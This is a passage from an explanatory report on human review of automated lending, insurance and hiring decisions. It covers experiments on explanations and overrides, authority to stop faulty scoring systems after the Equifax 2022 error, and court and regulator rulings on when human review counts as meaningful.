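*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), another field experiment in lending, provides some of the most encouraging evidence on explanations. It varied whether loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation. In an interview with ASU News, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says the algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually right. She says evaluators improved on it in a small number of cases, mainly where its reasons seemed to contradict each other. For example, the software might recommend refusal but highlight factors that point towards repayment.

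Evaluators who saw the reasons were better at choosing when to disagree with the algorithm, though they didn't disagree much more often. Together with the algorithm, they refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more of the risky ones, and they outperformed both the algorithm alone and people alone. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The successful evaluators resemble underwriter B, who overrides rarely and is usually right when she does.

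Lu gives no figures in the interview, so the improvement might be large or small. He calls the result fairer because wrongful refusals harm people. That is a good reason to reduce them, but a lower total doesn't show whether men and women benefited equally, as B's record illustrates.

The method also wouldn't have helped Ms Brandt or Mr Lindner, because everything in their explanations supports refusal. A reviewer needs something to compare the explanation with to notice an outdated record or a missing fact. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang ran a field experiment with a large Asian microloan company and found that evaluators made significantly better approval decisions when they had both a lot of information and the machine's explanations. The combination also reduced gender bias, so accuracy and equal treatment can improve together. Lu and Zhang also worked on the first experiment, so it would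 be useful for other researchers to repeat both.

Explanations don't always help. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even though they used the algorithm over several rounds and received an explanation of it. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also saw how the model graded each characteristic but still chose no better than people without advice.

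An older lending experiment supports the same conclusion. In 2019, Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict whether borrowers would repay, with help from a risk assessment. They tried adding explanations, telling people the outcome after each prediction, and having them make a prediction before they saw the assessment. Participants couldn't judge the assessment's accuracy or their own well under any of these conditions, and they didn't rely on the assessment more when it performed better. They were lay people without a lender's experience or responsibilities, so the experiment is weak evidence about trained underwriters. Still, it suggests that recording underwriters' first opinions doesn't necessarily teach them when to change their minds.

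There is less evidence on training. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed wanted clearer guidance on when to override. The suppliers in the slider experiment received an email and could attend a free webinar about when to use the slider, so some of their improvement may have come from the instructions. Neither experiment isolates the effect of training.

### Testing the three views on the same files

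Reviewers may also stop paying attention when a system is very good. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* presents a formal model in which people have less reason to make an effort as the AI improves, so a person working with a better AI can produce worse results. An underwriter who has found nothing wrong in her last 300 files has little reason to look closely at the next one.

Planted errors, which the EDPS checklist recommends, might keep her alert, although the lending experiments described here don't test that. If the lender plants only errors, an underwriter who overrides every refusal would get a perfect result, so the test also has to include correct refusals. To check for differences between groups, the lender can prepare two versions of each file that differ only in the applicant's sex and give them to different underwriters.

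Suppose a lender prepares 200 refused applications. In 20 of them, as in Ms Brandt's, a repaid loan still appears as open. In another 20 a large loan is about to end, as in Mr Lindner's. The other 160 refusals are correct. Actors play the applicants, and some of those with a bad case are persuasive. The lender then tries different kinds of review, with these invented results:

| | Software alone | Underwriters read the file | Underwriters also contact the applicant | Underwriters may only correct records |
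|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid loan found (out of 20) | 0 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Ending loan taken into account (out of 20) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Correct refusals overturned (out of 160) | 0 | 16 | 24 | 2 |
| Right decisions (out of 200) | 160 | 154 | 164 | 174 |

In the last column, underwriters also contact the applicant but can't override the score. This is the most accurate kind of review in this example, and people who want to limit human review would choose it. Someone who believes in individual justice would reply that contacting applicants with full discretion prevents 28 wrongful refusals instead of 16, and that correcting records couldn't help the other 12 people. The two sides would disagree about how many bad loans a lender should accept to avoid one wrongful refusal, which no experiment can settle.

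The bankers in the game worked much like the underwriters who only read the file, and added nothing to the model's accuracy. The suppliers and the Chinese loan officers could use what they knew or heard about the customer, which helped, at least for the less transparent businesses. None of these experiments tests the last column, so the case for allowing only corrections still depends on reasoning about files like Ms Brandt's rather than on measured results. A supporter of system oversight would want the lender to repeat the whole test after each change to the model or the workload, since results from one year's staff and software may not hold for the next.

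In a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show it doesn't prevent harm. By that standard, a lender with these results should stop treating file review as a safeguard. It could instead have the same underwriters phone the people it is about to refuse.

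## Who can stop the system, and on what evidence?

Suppose an underwriter phones the people she is about to refuse, and in the same week Ms Brandt and two other applicants tell her that they have repaid loans from the same bank, and can prove it. The underwriter can correct their files, but the system will go on refusing other customers of that bank, so somebody has to decide whether to stop it.

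### How much to stop

Stop authority doesn't have to mean switching everything off. A lender can choose from several degrees:

| What the lender stops | When this fits | Who should be able to order it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One file | Somebody doubts one applicant's result | The underwriter reviewing it | The applicant waits |
| One indicator | The system calculates it wrongly or gives it too much weight | The head of model validation | Scores change for everyone |
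| Automatic refusals | The system may be refusing people wrongly | A senior underwriter | Underwriters get many more files |
| The current version, by returning to an earlier one | The trouble began with an update | The manager who runs the software | The old version may have faults too |
| The whole system | Nobody knows which results to trust | A named senior manager, with a deputy | Applications pile up |

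The table follows the principle that a stop should require less seniority and less evidence if it causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. The laws discussed here don't divide the powers this way.

Disabling one indicator can change many decisions. If Ms Brandt's lender drops the number of open loans from its formula and leaves the cut-off at 610, an applicant with three loans can spend up to 45% of income on debt and still pass (700 − 90 = 610), whereas the limit was previously 22.5%. The lender could instead treat everyone as having two loans, but then Ms Brandt would score 700 − 82 − 30 = 588 and the system would refuse her again, because its figure for her debt payments still includes the repaid loan.

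Returning to an earlier version wouldn't help her either, since the old formula would use the same wrong records. Suspending automatic refusals works better because, in this formula, a repaid loan that the bureau still lists as open can only lower a score. The lender can therefore keep accepting people automatically and send the refusals to underwriters. The Chinese lender that gave its loan officers the final say made a similar change, though it did so to lend more, not because of a fault. Lenders have little reason to announce that they've suspended a faulty model, so a supervisor who wants an example will probably have to ask for one.

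The underwriter who spotted the pattern should be able to report it from the file she is working on, by recording which entry is wrong, where it came from and what proved it. A named analyst then looks for other refusals that involve the same bank and answers her by a deadline, such as the end of the next working day. If the analyst misses the deadline, her report goes to the person who can suspend refusals.

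The EDPS checklist recommends documented escalation procedures and a way to settle disagreements between two overseers, or between a person and a system that reports high confidence. This should include a tie-breaker and, where necessary, a decision by senior management. If a general fault is suspected, a sensible tie-breaker would be to keep the affected refusals on hold until the analyst has an answer.

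According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025) against Equifax, the credit bureau processed about 765,000 consumer disputes a month, but when it handled a dispute, it had no way of considering whether the company that supplied the entry had a wider problem. The order requires Equifax to track how often each supplier gives illogical answers, how often consumers have to dispute the same item again, and how often the supplier insists that disputed data is correct. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

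### When EU law requires a stop

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to halt a high-risk system safely, for example with a stop button. It doesn't specify how much evidence they need before halting the system, or oblige anyone to do so.

Article 26(5) of the EU AI Act requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if the deployer has reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. "Reason to consider" and "may" set a low standard of proof, so a lender can't wait until it is certain. But the risk must go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, so an ordinary rate of mistakes wouldn't qualify.

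A faulty indicator that makes the system refuse women more often clearly threatens a fundamental right. It is less clear whether a batch of outdated loan entries does, although the protection of personal data is also a fundamental right. Article 26(5) refers to suspending use of "that system" and doesn't mention partial stops. A lender that keeps using the system but sends its refusals to underwriters would have to argue that this removes the risk.

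Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following financial services law. This exemption mentions only monitoring, so it seems not to cover the duty to suspend. But both duties are in the same subparagraph, so a bank might argue that financial services law replaces both. A bank can avoid this dispute by writing a duty to suspend into its own rules.

The EDPS checklist calls the power to pause an entire system "stop-the-line" authority, and recommends a formal mechanism to protect an operator who uses it because she suspects a systemic problem. The protection matters most when she is wrong. If a lender praises justified stops but reduces her bonus for applications lost to a false alarm, she will wait for more evidence while the system continues to refuse people.

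### The Equifax scoring error

On 17 March 2022, Equifax changed the code on a server that calculated credit scores for lenders. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the company, some scoring models then used a fixed date instead of the current one. The CFPB found that Equifax had put "test code" into live use.

Suppose the fixed date was 1 January 2021 and an applicant opened her oldest account on 1 April 2019. On 1 April 2022 the account was 36 months old, but the faulty code would have calculated its age as 21 months. The age of the oldest account and the number of inquiries within one month were among the indicators that Equifax acknowledged might be wrong, according to an industry source in National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Credit Scores Glitch Still Being Analyzed*.

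Equifax's error didn't change the credit reports, so an underwriter could have checked every entry against the applicant's documents and found nothing wrong. If her lender had also bought the indicators, she could have compared an account's opening date in the report with the age Equifax had calculated. With only the score, she might at best have noticed that it was unusually far from another bureau's score for the same person.

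Equifax opened an investigation on 22 March, five days after the error began, when the models had returned unexpected scores. The Pennsylvania Attorney General doesn't identify who first noticed them. Five days is fairly quick, but Equifax only partly fixed the error on 6 April and took until 8 April to fix it fully. Lenders were still using the scores to make decisions during those 17 days after the investigation opened.

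Lenders heard about the problem much later. At an investor conference in June, Equifax's chief executive said the company had been working with customers on it for the past five or six weeks, according to Equifax (2022). That work would have started around 20 April at the earliest, nearly two weeks after the full repair. *Equifax OMS Issue Remediated* (2022), a 19 May notice from SharperLending, through which mortgage lenders obtain credit files, put the share of affected files at about 12%. In *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores*, Goode (2022) cited a source who said Equifax wasn't notifying consumers at that time.

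On 1 June, the mortgage company Fannie Mae reminded lenders in *Equifax Coding Error* (2022) of their duty to correct wrong credit data they had submitted to its automated underwriting system. Equifax's mistake had thus become an input to Fannie Mae's system. In a letter to Equifax, US Senator Warren's office wrote that the company's "inability or unwillingness" to give the public, lenders and consumers full information was deeply troubling.

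A lender can't stop the system over a fault it hasn't heard about. It can reduce this risk by requiring its credit bureau to warn it within a day of opening an investigation into wrong scores, even if nobody knows the cause yet. The lender could then pause refusals near the cut-off or use another bureau's scores.

The published numbers of people affected look inconsistent because they measure different things. The largest comes from a consumer class action against the company, summarised in Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026).

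| Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 million people | Any score or indicator sent to a third party that differed because of the error | Orrick |
| More than 600,000 people | Scores at least 10 points too low | CFPB |
| 139,000 people | Scores at least 25 points too low | CFPB |
| Fewer than 300,000 people | Scores that shifted by at least 25 points, among people seeking credit | Equifax |

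The last number is probably higher than the 139,000 because scores can also shift upwards. Equifax pointed out that a changed score doesn't necessarily change a lender's decision, but even a small change can do so for somebody near a cut-off. An applicant whose score dropped from 612 to 605 would fail at Ms Brandt's lender but wouldn't be among the 600,000.

In January 2025 the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million for the scoring error and for its handling of disputes and identity theft. The CFPB found that consumers couldn't avoid the error or "the method and speed with which the company responded". It ordered Equifax to review system changes likely to materially affect consumer files, and to monitor the results of changes afterwards. Pennsylvania's settlement requires similar reviews, as well as training on keeping test and live systems apart. Neither the order nor the settlement requires Equifax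 to name a person who can halt scoring, so both do more to prevent a faulty update than to stop one already in use.

### Warning signs

A cluster of similar overrides or corrections is often the earliest sign of a fault, because underwriters hear from applicants. Suppose underwriters usually correct two files a week involving one bank's loans, and this week they correct nine. If the corrections are independent of one another, chance would produce nine or more in only about one week in 4,200. But a lender that tracks 500 such banks would get a false alarm about every eight weeks. A cluster is a good reason to hold refusals involving that bank while an analyst checks them, but it is a weak reason to halt the whole system.

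The lender can also compare inputs and scores with those of earlier weeks, though an error can take days to show clearly in an average. Suppose an error lowers 12% of scores by 20 points, so the average score falls by 2.4 points. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 80 points, the average of a day's 2,000 applications typically varies by about 1.8 points by chance (80 ÷ √2,000). A 2.4-point drop on one day is therefore weak evidence of an error. Over five days, the chance variation shrinks to 0.8 points, so the same drop is much harder to attribute to chance.

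A better test after an update is to score the same saved applications with the old code and the new code on the same day. Because the applications are identical, any difference in scores must come from the code. This test could have exposed a fixed date before any lender received a score, if some of the saved applications had indicators that depended on the date.

Defaults and insurance claims usually arrive too late to inform a decision to stop the system. The Equifax error lasted about three weeks, but a borrower whom a lender accepts by mistake may not miss a payment for months, and a life insurer may wait years for a claim. These results are more useful for deciding whether an indicator's weight is justified, or whether an older version of the model predicted better.

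The right response to a difference between groups can depend on when it began. If a lender has refused 30% of men and 30% of women for months, and the rate for women jumps to 36% in the week after an update, the update is the likely cause. The lender can return to the earlier version while it investigates. If the gap has existed for years, the earlier version probably has it too, so the lender has to find the indicator responsible. In the meantime, it can suspend refusals for everyone in the affected range of scores. It shouldn't suspend them only for women, since that would treat applicants differently because of their sex.

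### How many files to check

If a lender only suspects a fault, it can check a random sample of files. When the fault affects a share *p* of all files, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files all escape it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one faulty file, the lender has to bring this down to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If a fault affects 2% of files, the lender needs to review 149 randomly chosen files to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty file (ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3). This assumes that reviewers recognise every faulty file. If they recognise only half, the share they can detect drops to 1%, and the lender needs 299 files.

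| Share of files with the fault | Files needed if reviewers recognise every case | Files needed if they recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 24 | 49 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The first row matches the share of files that the Equifax error affected. A lender that could recalculate the indicators would probably have found the error by checking a few dozen files. Comparing credit reports with applicants' documents alone would have missed it at any sample size, because the reports were right.

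Sampling a fixed percentage of decisions can give a small firm too few files to detect a fault reliably. The checklist gives the example of sampling 10% of decision logs. If a fault affects 2% of files, a small insurer with 100 decisions would check 10 and have only an 18% chance of including a faulty one, while a lender with 2,000 decisions would check 200 and have a 98% chance. The EDPS also wants samples to include both positive and negative results. A lender that samples only refusals would miss an error that raises scores.

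A clean sample doesn't prove that the system is sound. If reviewers who would recognise every case of a fault find none in 149 files, the fault is unlikely to affect 2% or more of all files, but it could easily affect 1% without appearing in the sample. At 2,000 applications a day, a 1% fault would affect 20 people daily.

The underwriter's report can make the search much shorter. Suppose a stale loan affects 40% of refused applicants who have borrowed from Ms Brandt's old bank. A random sample of six of their files then has a 95% chance of including at least one affected file.

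### What a stop costs

Suppose a lender receives 2,000 applications a day and an underwriter can decide 12, which gives her 40 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. Replacing the system completely takes 2,000 ÷ 12 = 166.7, or 167 people. A narrower stop needs far fewer:

| What underwriters take over | Files a day | Underwriters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every application | 2,000 | 167 |
| All refusals, if the system refuses 30% | 600 | 50 |
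| Refusals involving the old bank, if these are 5% of refusals | 30 | 3 |

If the lender has only 20 underwriters and halts the whole system, the underwriters can decide 240 applications a day and the other 1,760 wait. After five days the backlog is 8,800, which would take the same 20 people almost 37 working days to clear even if nobody else applied. If managers told them to decide every application on the day it arrived, each underwriter would have 100 files a day and less than five minutes for each.

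The lender can compare the cost of a stop with the harm it prevents. Suppose an extra underwriter costs €300 a day, and stale entries cause 12 wrongful refusals a day, all among the old bank's customers. Sending all 600 refusals to 50 underwriters costs €15,000 a day, or €1,250 for each wrongful refusal if they catch all 12. If there is only an even chance that the fault exists, the expected cost rises to €2,500 each. Holding only the 30 refusals of the old bank's customers takes three underwriters and costs €900 a day, which is €75 for each wrongful refusal, or €150 at even odds. The lender would have trouble justifying not holding those 30.

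Stopping the system can also make decisions worse. Suppose a model normally gets 90% of decisions right and a fault reduces this to 88%. Replacing it with hurried underwriters who get 85% right would leave applicants as a whole worse off. People who want to limit human review would therefore prefer to fall back on an earlier version of the model, if it doesn't have the fault. But when all the extra mistakes fall on one group, a lender may have good reason to accept a less accurate fallback for a few days.

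The power to stop the system is useful only if the lender has prepared a fallback in advance. The lender should keep the previous version ready to run, decide which staff will move to underwriting, and draft a message telling applicants that their decisions will take longer. A life insurer can often ask applicants to wait, but a store that offers credit at the checkout may have to stop offering it.

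### When to restart

The person who orders a stop may act on suspicion, but whoever wants to restart the system should have to show that it is safe. Normal-looking scores aren't enough, because a partial repair can produce them. Equifax said in August 2022 that it had fixed its credit score error on 6 April, and Fannie Mae had given lenders the same end date. Equifax now gives 8 April, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). A lender that used the earlier date to look for affected applicants could have missed people whose scores were wrong in the last two days.

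Before restarting the system, a lender should be able to reproduce the fault and explain what caused it. It should then run the repaired system on saved applications, including some that the fault affected, and have somebody who didn't write the repair approve the results. Automatic acceptances can resume first if the fault only lowered scores. When automatic refusals resume, underwriters can check a random sample before the letters go out. If they are likely to miss half the faults, they need to check 299 files to have a 95% chance of detecting a fault that affects 2% of refusals. The lender should decide beforehand what result would make it stop the system again.

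### Reopening past decisions

Fixing the software doesn't correct the errors it has already made. The CFPB describes a second Equifax coding error from March 2022, which duplicated disputed debt-collection entries in 46,400 files. Equifax fixed the code on 12 April but didn't finish removing the duplicates until at least November. During the removal, it found another 10,000 duplicates dating back as far as January 2020.

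The most useful method for reopening decisions comes from Equifax's analysis of the scoring error. According to the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Equifax compared the affected scores and indicators with simulated versions that corrected for the error. A lender can do the same for its decisions. A lender with 2,000 applications a day makes 30,000 decisions over 15 working days. If a fault affected 12% of them, it has 3,600 to rerun, which software can do quickly. If 90 of those applicants pass the cut-off when their decisions are rerun, one underwriter reopening 12 files a day could get through them in about eight days.

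Rerunning past applications only works if the lender has kept the inputs and the version of the formula it used. The lender should rerun accepted applications as well as refused ones, because an error can raise an interest rate or an insurance premium without causing a refusal. It should also contact affected applicants itself, since they have no reason to suspect that their scores are wrong.

Equifax left much of the work of correcting the effects of its coding error to its customers. It notified lenders and insurers by the summer of 2022 and offered to reimburse them for correcting interest rates and premiums, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. Dozens of them compensated their own customers and claimed the money back from Equifax. In 2024 Pennsylvania was still urging lenders and insurers to review the loans and policies they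 had issued in March and April 2022, according to the state Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*. But a review of issued loans can't identify applicants whom lenders refused, and correcting interest rates doesn't help them.

On 17 August 2026 a federal court gave preliminary approval to a $100 million class settlement for the roughly four million people affected by the Equifax credit score error. If everyone claimed, each would get $25 before legal and administrative costs. Payments would be larger if fewer people claimed. Everyone with a valid claim gets an equal share, so a person whose score barely moved receives as much as one who lost a mortgage. Equifax denies wrongdoing. The final hearing is due on 22 January 2027, according to Kiplinger, almost five years after the error. A lender that reruns its decisions within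 days of an error can still offer a wrongly refused applicant the loan she asked for.

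## When human review has been judged legally inadequate

Suppose Ms Brandt never gets such an offer and sues the lender. She argues that the software refused her and that the underwriter merely signed the refusal. The lender replies that a trained employee reviewed her file. The court would have very few rulings on underwriters to guide it. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) calls the 1995 rule that preceded Article 22 a "dead letter".

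The most detailed rulings on what reviewers did concern drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Together with regulators' findings, they suggest five ways a review can fail. The reviewer may know too little about the case, leave no evidence of having judged it, simply follow the system, lack power over the result, or look at the case too late.

### Reviewers who don't know the case

In the main Uber case, the company had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber claimed that software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber said that, under its internal protocols, they were to consider other facts before confirming or ruling out fraud. As described, this process is more careful than having one underwriter confirm 200 refusals a day.

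On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal nevertheless ruled that Uber had removed three of the four drivers by solely automated decisions, in breach of Article 22. Uber hadn't explained how its employees influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anybody had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The employees worked in Kraków, and according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, the court added that Uber hadn't made clear how qualified or knowledgeable they were. The court also held that Uber had wrongly refused to tell the three drivers about the automated decision-making.

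The fourth driver lost the Article 22 claim. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account. Nobody disputed that, so the court found it plausible enough that a person had really intervened.

An interview would have helped Ms Brandt too, but the ruling doesn't require underwriters to phone every applicant. Uber accused its drivers of dishonesty, which is hard to judge fairly without hearing from them, whereas an underwriter can sometimes tell from documents alone that a person can't afford a loan. The reasoning fits best when a lender or insurer suspects fraud, such as when a life insurer's software flags an applicant's answer about smoking as false. A phone call is also weak evidence of meaningful review if the underwriter only reads out the refusal.

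### Reviews that leave no evidence

Two years earlier, the Amsterdam District Court had reached the opposite conclusion about the same risk team. De Clercq, a Dutch law firm, reports that Uber closed an account only if two employees agreed, and that the court accepted this explanation as showing meaningful human intervention.

The Court of Appeal wanted to know what the employees had actually done. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had contacted after a first warning and a temporary block, and whose cases it had then decided based on a conversation. The summary ends by stating that every case involved meaningful human intervention, but this contradicts the reasoning it describes and other accounts of the judgment.

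In the Uber case, the court found that Uber hadn't shown its review to be much more than a symbolic act. A company that reviews cases carefully but keeps no evidence could therefore lose in the same way as one whose reviews are a sham. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a press release from the drivers' union ADCU, reports the finding less precisely, saying the court found that the review was "nothing more than a symbolic act".

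This reasoning applies almost unchanged to underwriting, because the lender controls the records and the applicant usually has none. A manual telling underwriters to read every file wouldn't be enough. Besides the record of Ms Brandt's own file, her lender could report that, of 5,000 applicants it was about to refuse last year, underwriters contacted 800 and approved 90, whereas Uber offered no comparable figures.

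*Human review*, the UK ICO's guidance on auditing AI systems, tells organisations to log each override and the reasons for it, as well as what reviewers considered when making their final decisions. An override log alone would not include Ms Brandt's case, because her underwriter agreed with the score.

The Amsterdam rulings also make it harder for applicants to get evidence. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the Court of Appeal for limiting the GDPR's right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view in 2020. On the Dutch reading, Ms Brandt could get an explanation only if her review was a formality, but she might need that explanation to show that it was. The court reduced this problem by expecting Uber to substantiate the human involvement it claimed.

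### Reviewers who follow the score

In 2026 the ICO published findings on employers that use software to score job applicants. Most said the software only supported their decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose which applicants advanced. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the evidence indicated that employers were in practice using the tools to make solely automated decisions.

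In one case study, the software rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red candidates' rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button. It also frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review lower-scoring candidates' scores or answers, and employers couldn't consistently show how they prevented excessive reliance on the scores.

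A single hiring process can therefore produce human decisions for the successful candidates and automated ones for the rest. The same could easily happen at a lender. Suppose an underwriter handles 100 files in a day. She spends ten minutes on each of the 40 that the system recommends accepting and 20 seconds on each of the 60 that it recommends refusing. She has not seriously examined the refusals, but this is not apparent from her average of 4.2 minutes a file (420 minutes in total). A lender that wants to prove its reviews are meaningful should report the time separately for each recommendation.

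The ICO also gives an example of adequate review. A recruiter reads all the scores, profiles and answers, can consult other material such as CVs, considers the software's recommendations and decides on each candidate. The ICO doesn't require her to disagree with the software a certain number of times.

These findings show how a regulator weighs evidence, but they don't bind a court. The ICO expects employers to either provide meaningful human involvement for every candidate or apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. The same article of the UK GDPR governs lenders, so an underwriter who glances at low scores would have difficulty arguing for a different result.

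### Reviewers without power over the result

In the recruitment cases, hiring managers and technical or psychological specialists had helped to design and configure the scoring models, but this didn't let them change what happened to a particular applicant. The ICO didn't accept this as meaningful involvement, the same position it takes in its draft guidance. The employers therefore still had to either introduce proper reviews or provide safeguards.

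An Italian court went much further in a case about teachers. The education ministry had used software to place them in schools quickly, and the software assigned thousands to the wrong posts (Biber, 2024, *Between Humans and Machines*). In September 2019 an administrative court in Lazio held that software could only assist with such decisions, because it can't replace an official's own inquiry and judgement. Under that standard, a lender would have to give every applicant a full human decision. But the case concerned a public authority's administrative procedure, so the ruling only weakly supports imposing the same duty on a private lender.

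The Amsterdam appeal shows that formal authority to overturn a decision isn't enough, so Ms Brandt's lender would be wise to produce examples of overrides. Uber's protocols allowed its risk team to rule out fraud, so the team could apparently clear a driver. The appeal therefore doesn't test what happens when a reviewer lacks that authority.

### Reviews that come too late

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending and removing drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had suspended some drivers for suspected fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken unnecessary detours. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that, according to the authority, computers also permanently removed some drivers with low ratings.

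Uber disputes this, saying that it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions were usually brief, and that its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions. But CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, which worked with the Dutch one, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the decisions at issue. On the authority's account, nobody took part before the drivers lost access, so it did not find that a reviewer had been careless. Uber plans to appeal, and Reuters notes that long appeals often reduce or reverse fines on large technology companies.

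The length of a suspension may also matter. In its 2021 ruling, the Amsterdam District Court had considered Uber's automatic temporary blocks too short to affect drivers significantly. The Dutch regulator took a stricter view, because drivers can't earn anything while their accounts are blocked.

A lender that refuses people automatically and reviews refusals only on request is in a similar position to the one the regulator described. It would also have little chance of arguing that the refusal was insignificant, because the GDPR's recitals use the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A temporary measure is harder to classify. If a bank's software blocks a credit card for ten minutes while an employee checks a payment, the effect is probably trivial. If it blocks the card for two weeks and the customer has no other way to pay, the situation is much closer to the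 drivers' case.

### Small decisions that add up

On the same day as the main Uber ruling, the Court of Appeal decided two cases about access to information on how Uber and Ola treated their drivers. According to the WageIndicator summary of the Uber case, six drivers wanted to know about their average ratings and the systems that matched them with passengers and set fares in advance. The court held that dynamic pricing, taken as a whole, considerably affected the drivers. Uber applied it to every passenger they carried, and these successive pricing decisions determined their income.

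In the other case, drivers asked Ola about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way it allocated rides. The WageIndicator summary says Ola had to give them enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. According to Metikoš, that could include the factors Uber and Ola had considered and their weights at an aggregate level. The court rejected the companies' claim that trade secrets entitled them to withhold everything, but it refused one Uber driver's request for information.

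The reasoning about fares could matter to insurers that reprice often. Suppose a car insurer's software raises a customer's monthly premium by €3 every month for a year. No single increase seems significant, but by the twelfth month she pays €36 more per month than at the start, and over the year she has paid an extra 3 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = €234. She could argue that a court should consider the increases together. Her argument would be weaker than the drivers', because the fares determined their income and she may be able to change insurer. A borrower with a fixed-rate loan doesn't need this argument, because the lender sets the price in a single decision.

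Fraud scores raise a similar question for insurers. Biber describes a 2020 case about SyRI, a Dutch government system that flagged people for possible investigation of welfare fraud. The Hague District Court held that a risk report significantly affected the person's private life, although it had no legal effect. An applicant whom an insurer has flagged for investigation can cite that holding to argue that the flag significantly affects them. But the court ruled against the system under human rights law and didn't decide whether the reports were automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

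### What the credit cases decided

The best-known enforcement cases on automated credit punished or prohibited something other than a poor human review:

| Case | Main fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Svea Ekonomi, Finnish equality tribunal, 2018 | Discrimination | Ban on the practice, with a conditional fine of €100,000 |
| Svea Ekonomi, Finnish data protection ombudsman, 2019 | An upper age limit and a poor explanation | Order to change its practices |
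| Credit card refusal, Berlin data protection authority, 2023 | Explanation | Fine of €300,000 |
| Credit card refusals, Hamburg data protection authority, 2025 | Explanation | Fine of €492,000 |
| Earnest, Massachusetts Attorney General, 2025 | Alleged discrimination and weak governance | Settlement of $2.5 million, with new controls |

The first case in the table comes closest to the argument for individual justice. Svea Ekonomi refused credit to the Finnish man, who would have received it if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal objected that the company had relied on statistics about other people instead of examining his own creditworthiness. But the tribunal ruled on the ground of discrimination, so a human reviewer who applied the same points for sex and language wouldn't have solved the problem.

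In 2019, after a complaint by a different person, the ombudsman rejected an upper age limit as a way of judging creditworthiness and ordered Svea Ekonomi to tell applicants more about the logic behind its decisions.

In Berlin, a bank refused a card to a customer with a high regular income and a good SCHUFA score. When he asked why, it gave him only general information about its scoring. The Hamburg company also refused cards to people with good credit and didn't properly explain why when they asked. Neither fine establishes that the company needed a person to approve each refusal or that a reviewer did a bad job.

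Earnest makes student loans. The Attorney General alleged that its automated underwriting put Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants at risk of unfair treatment, and that the company had failed to test its models for unequal effects. The Attorney General also alleged that Earnest had trained a model on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. More human involvement of that kind would have made the problem worse. The case settled, so no court tested the allegations.

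Regulators have a practical reason to pursue explanations instead of reviews. They can check a refusal letter against its legally required contents, but to judge a review they must reconstruct what an underwriter read and thought. Published rulings on how well an individual underwriter reviewed a file are hard to find, and the major 2026 ruling on automated decisions concerned drivers. Ms Brandt's court would therefore have to combine reasoning from other fields with the SCHUFA ruling, which concerned the score's influence, not the quality of the bank's review.

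### What follows when a review fails

If a court finds that the underwriter's involvement wasn't meaningful, Ms Brandt's refusal counts as a solely automated decision. In the EU, the decision could still be lawful under one of Article 22's exceptions, such as necessity for a contract, if the lender had the required safeguards. But a lender that believed its underwriters made the decisions may never have set up those safeguards or told applicants that the decisions were automated. A finding that one review was inadequate can therefore reveal several other breaches across thousands of files.

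In the UK, the same finding has milder consequences for most lenders. As *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the law now permits most automated consumer credit decisions by default. Lenders must tell applicants about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Insurers that use health data still face tighter limits.

The safeguards can be inexpensive. *The European Union general data protection regulation* gives the example of a phone line that customers can call to ask a person to reconsider an automated decision about their insurance contract. But if Ms Brandt's call goes to the same underwriter, who still handles 200 files a day, the lender has repeated the failure.

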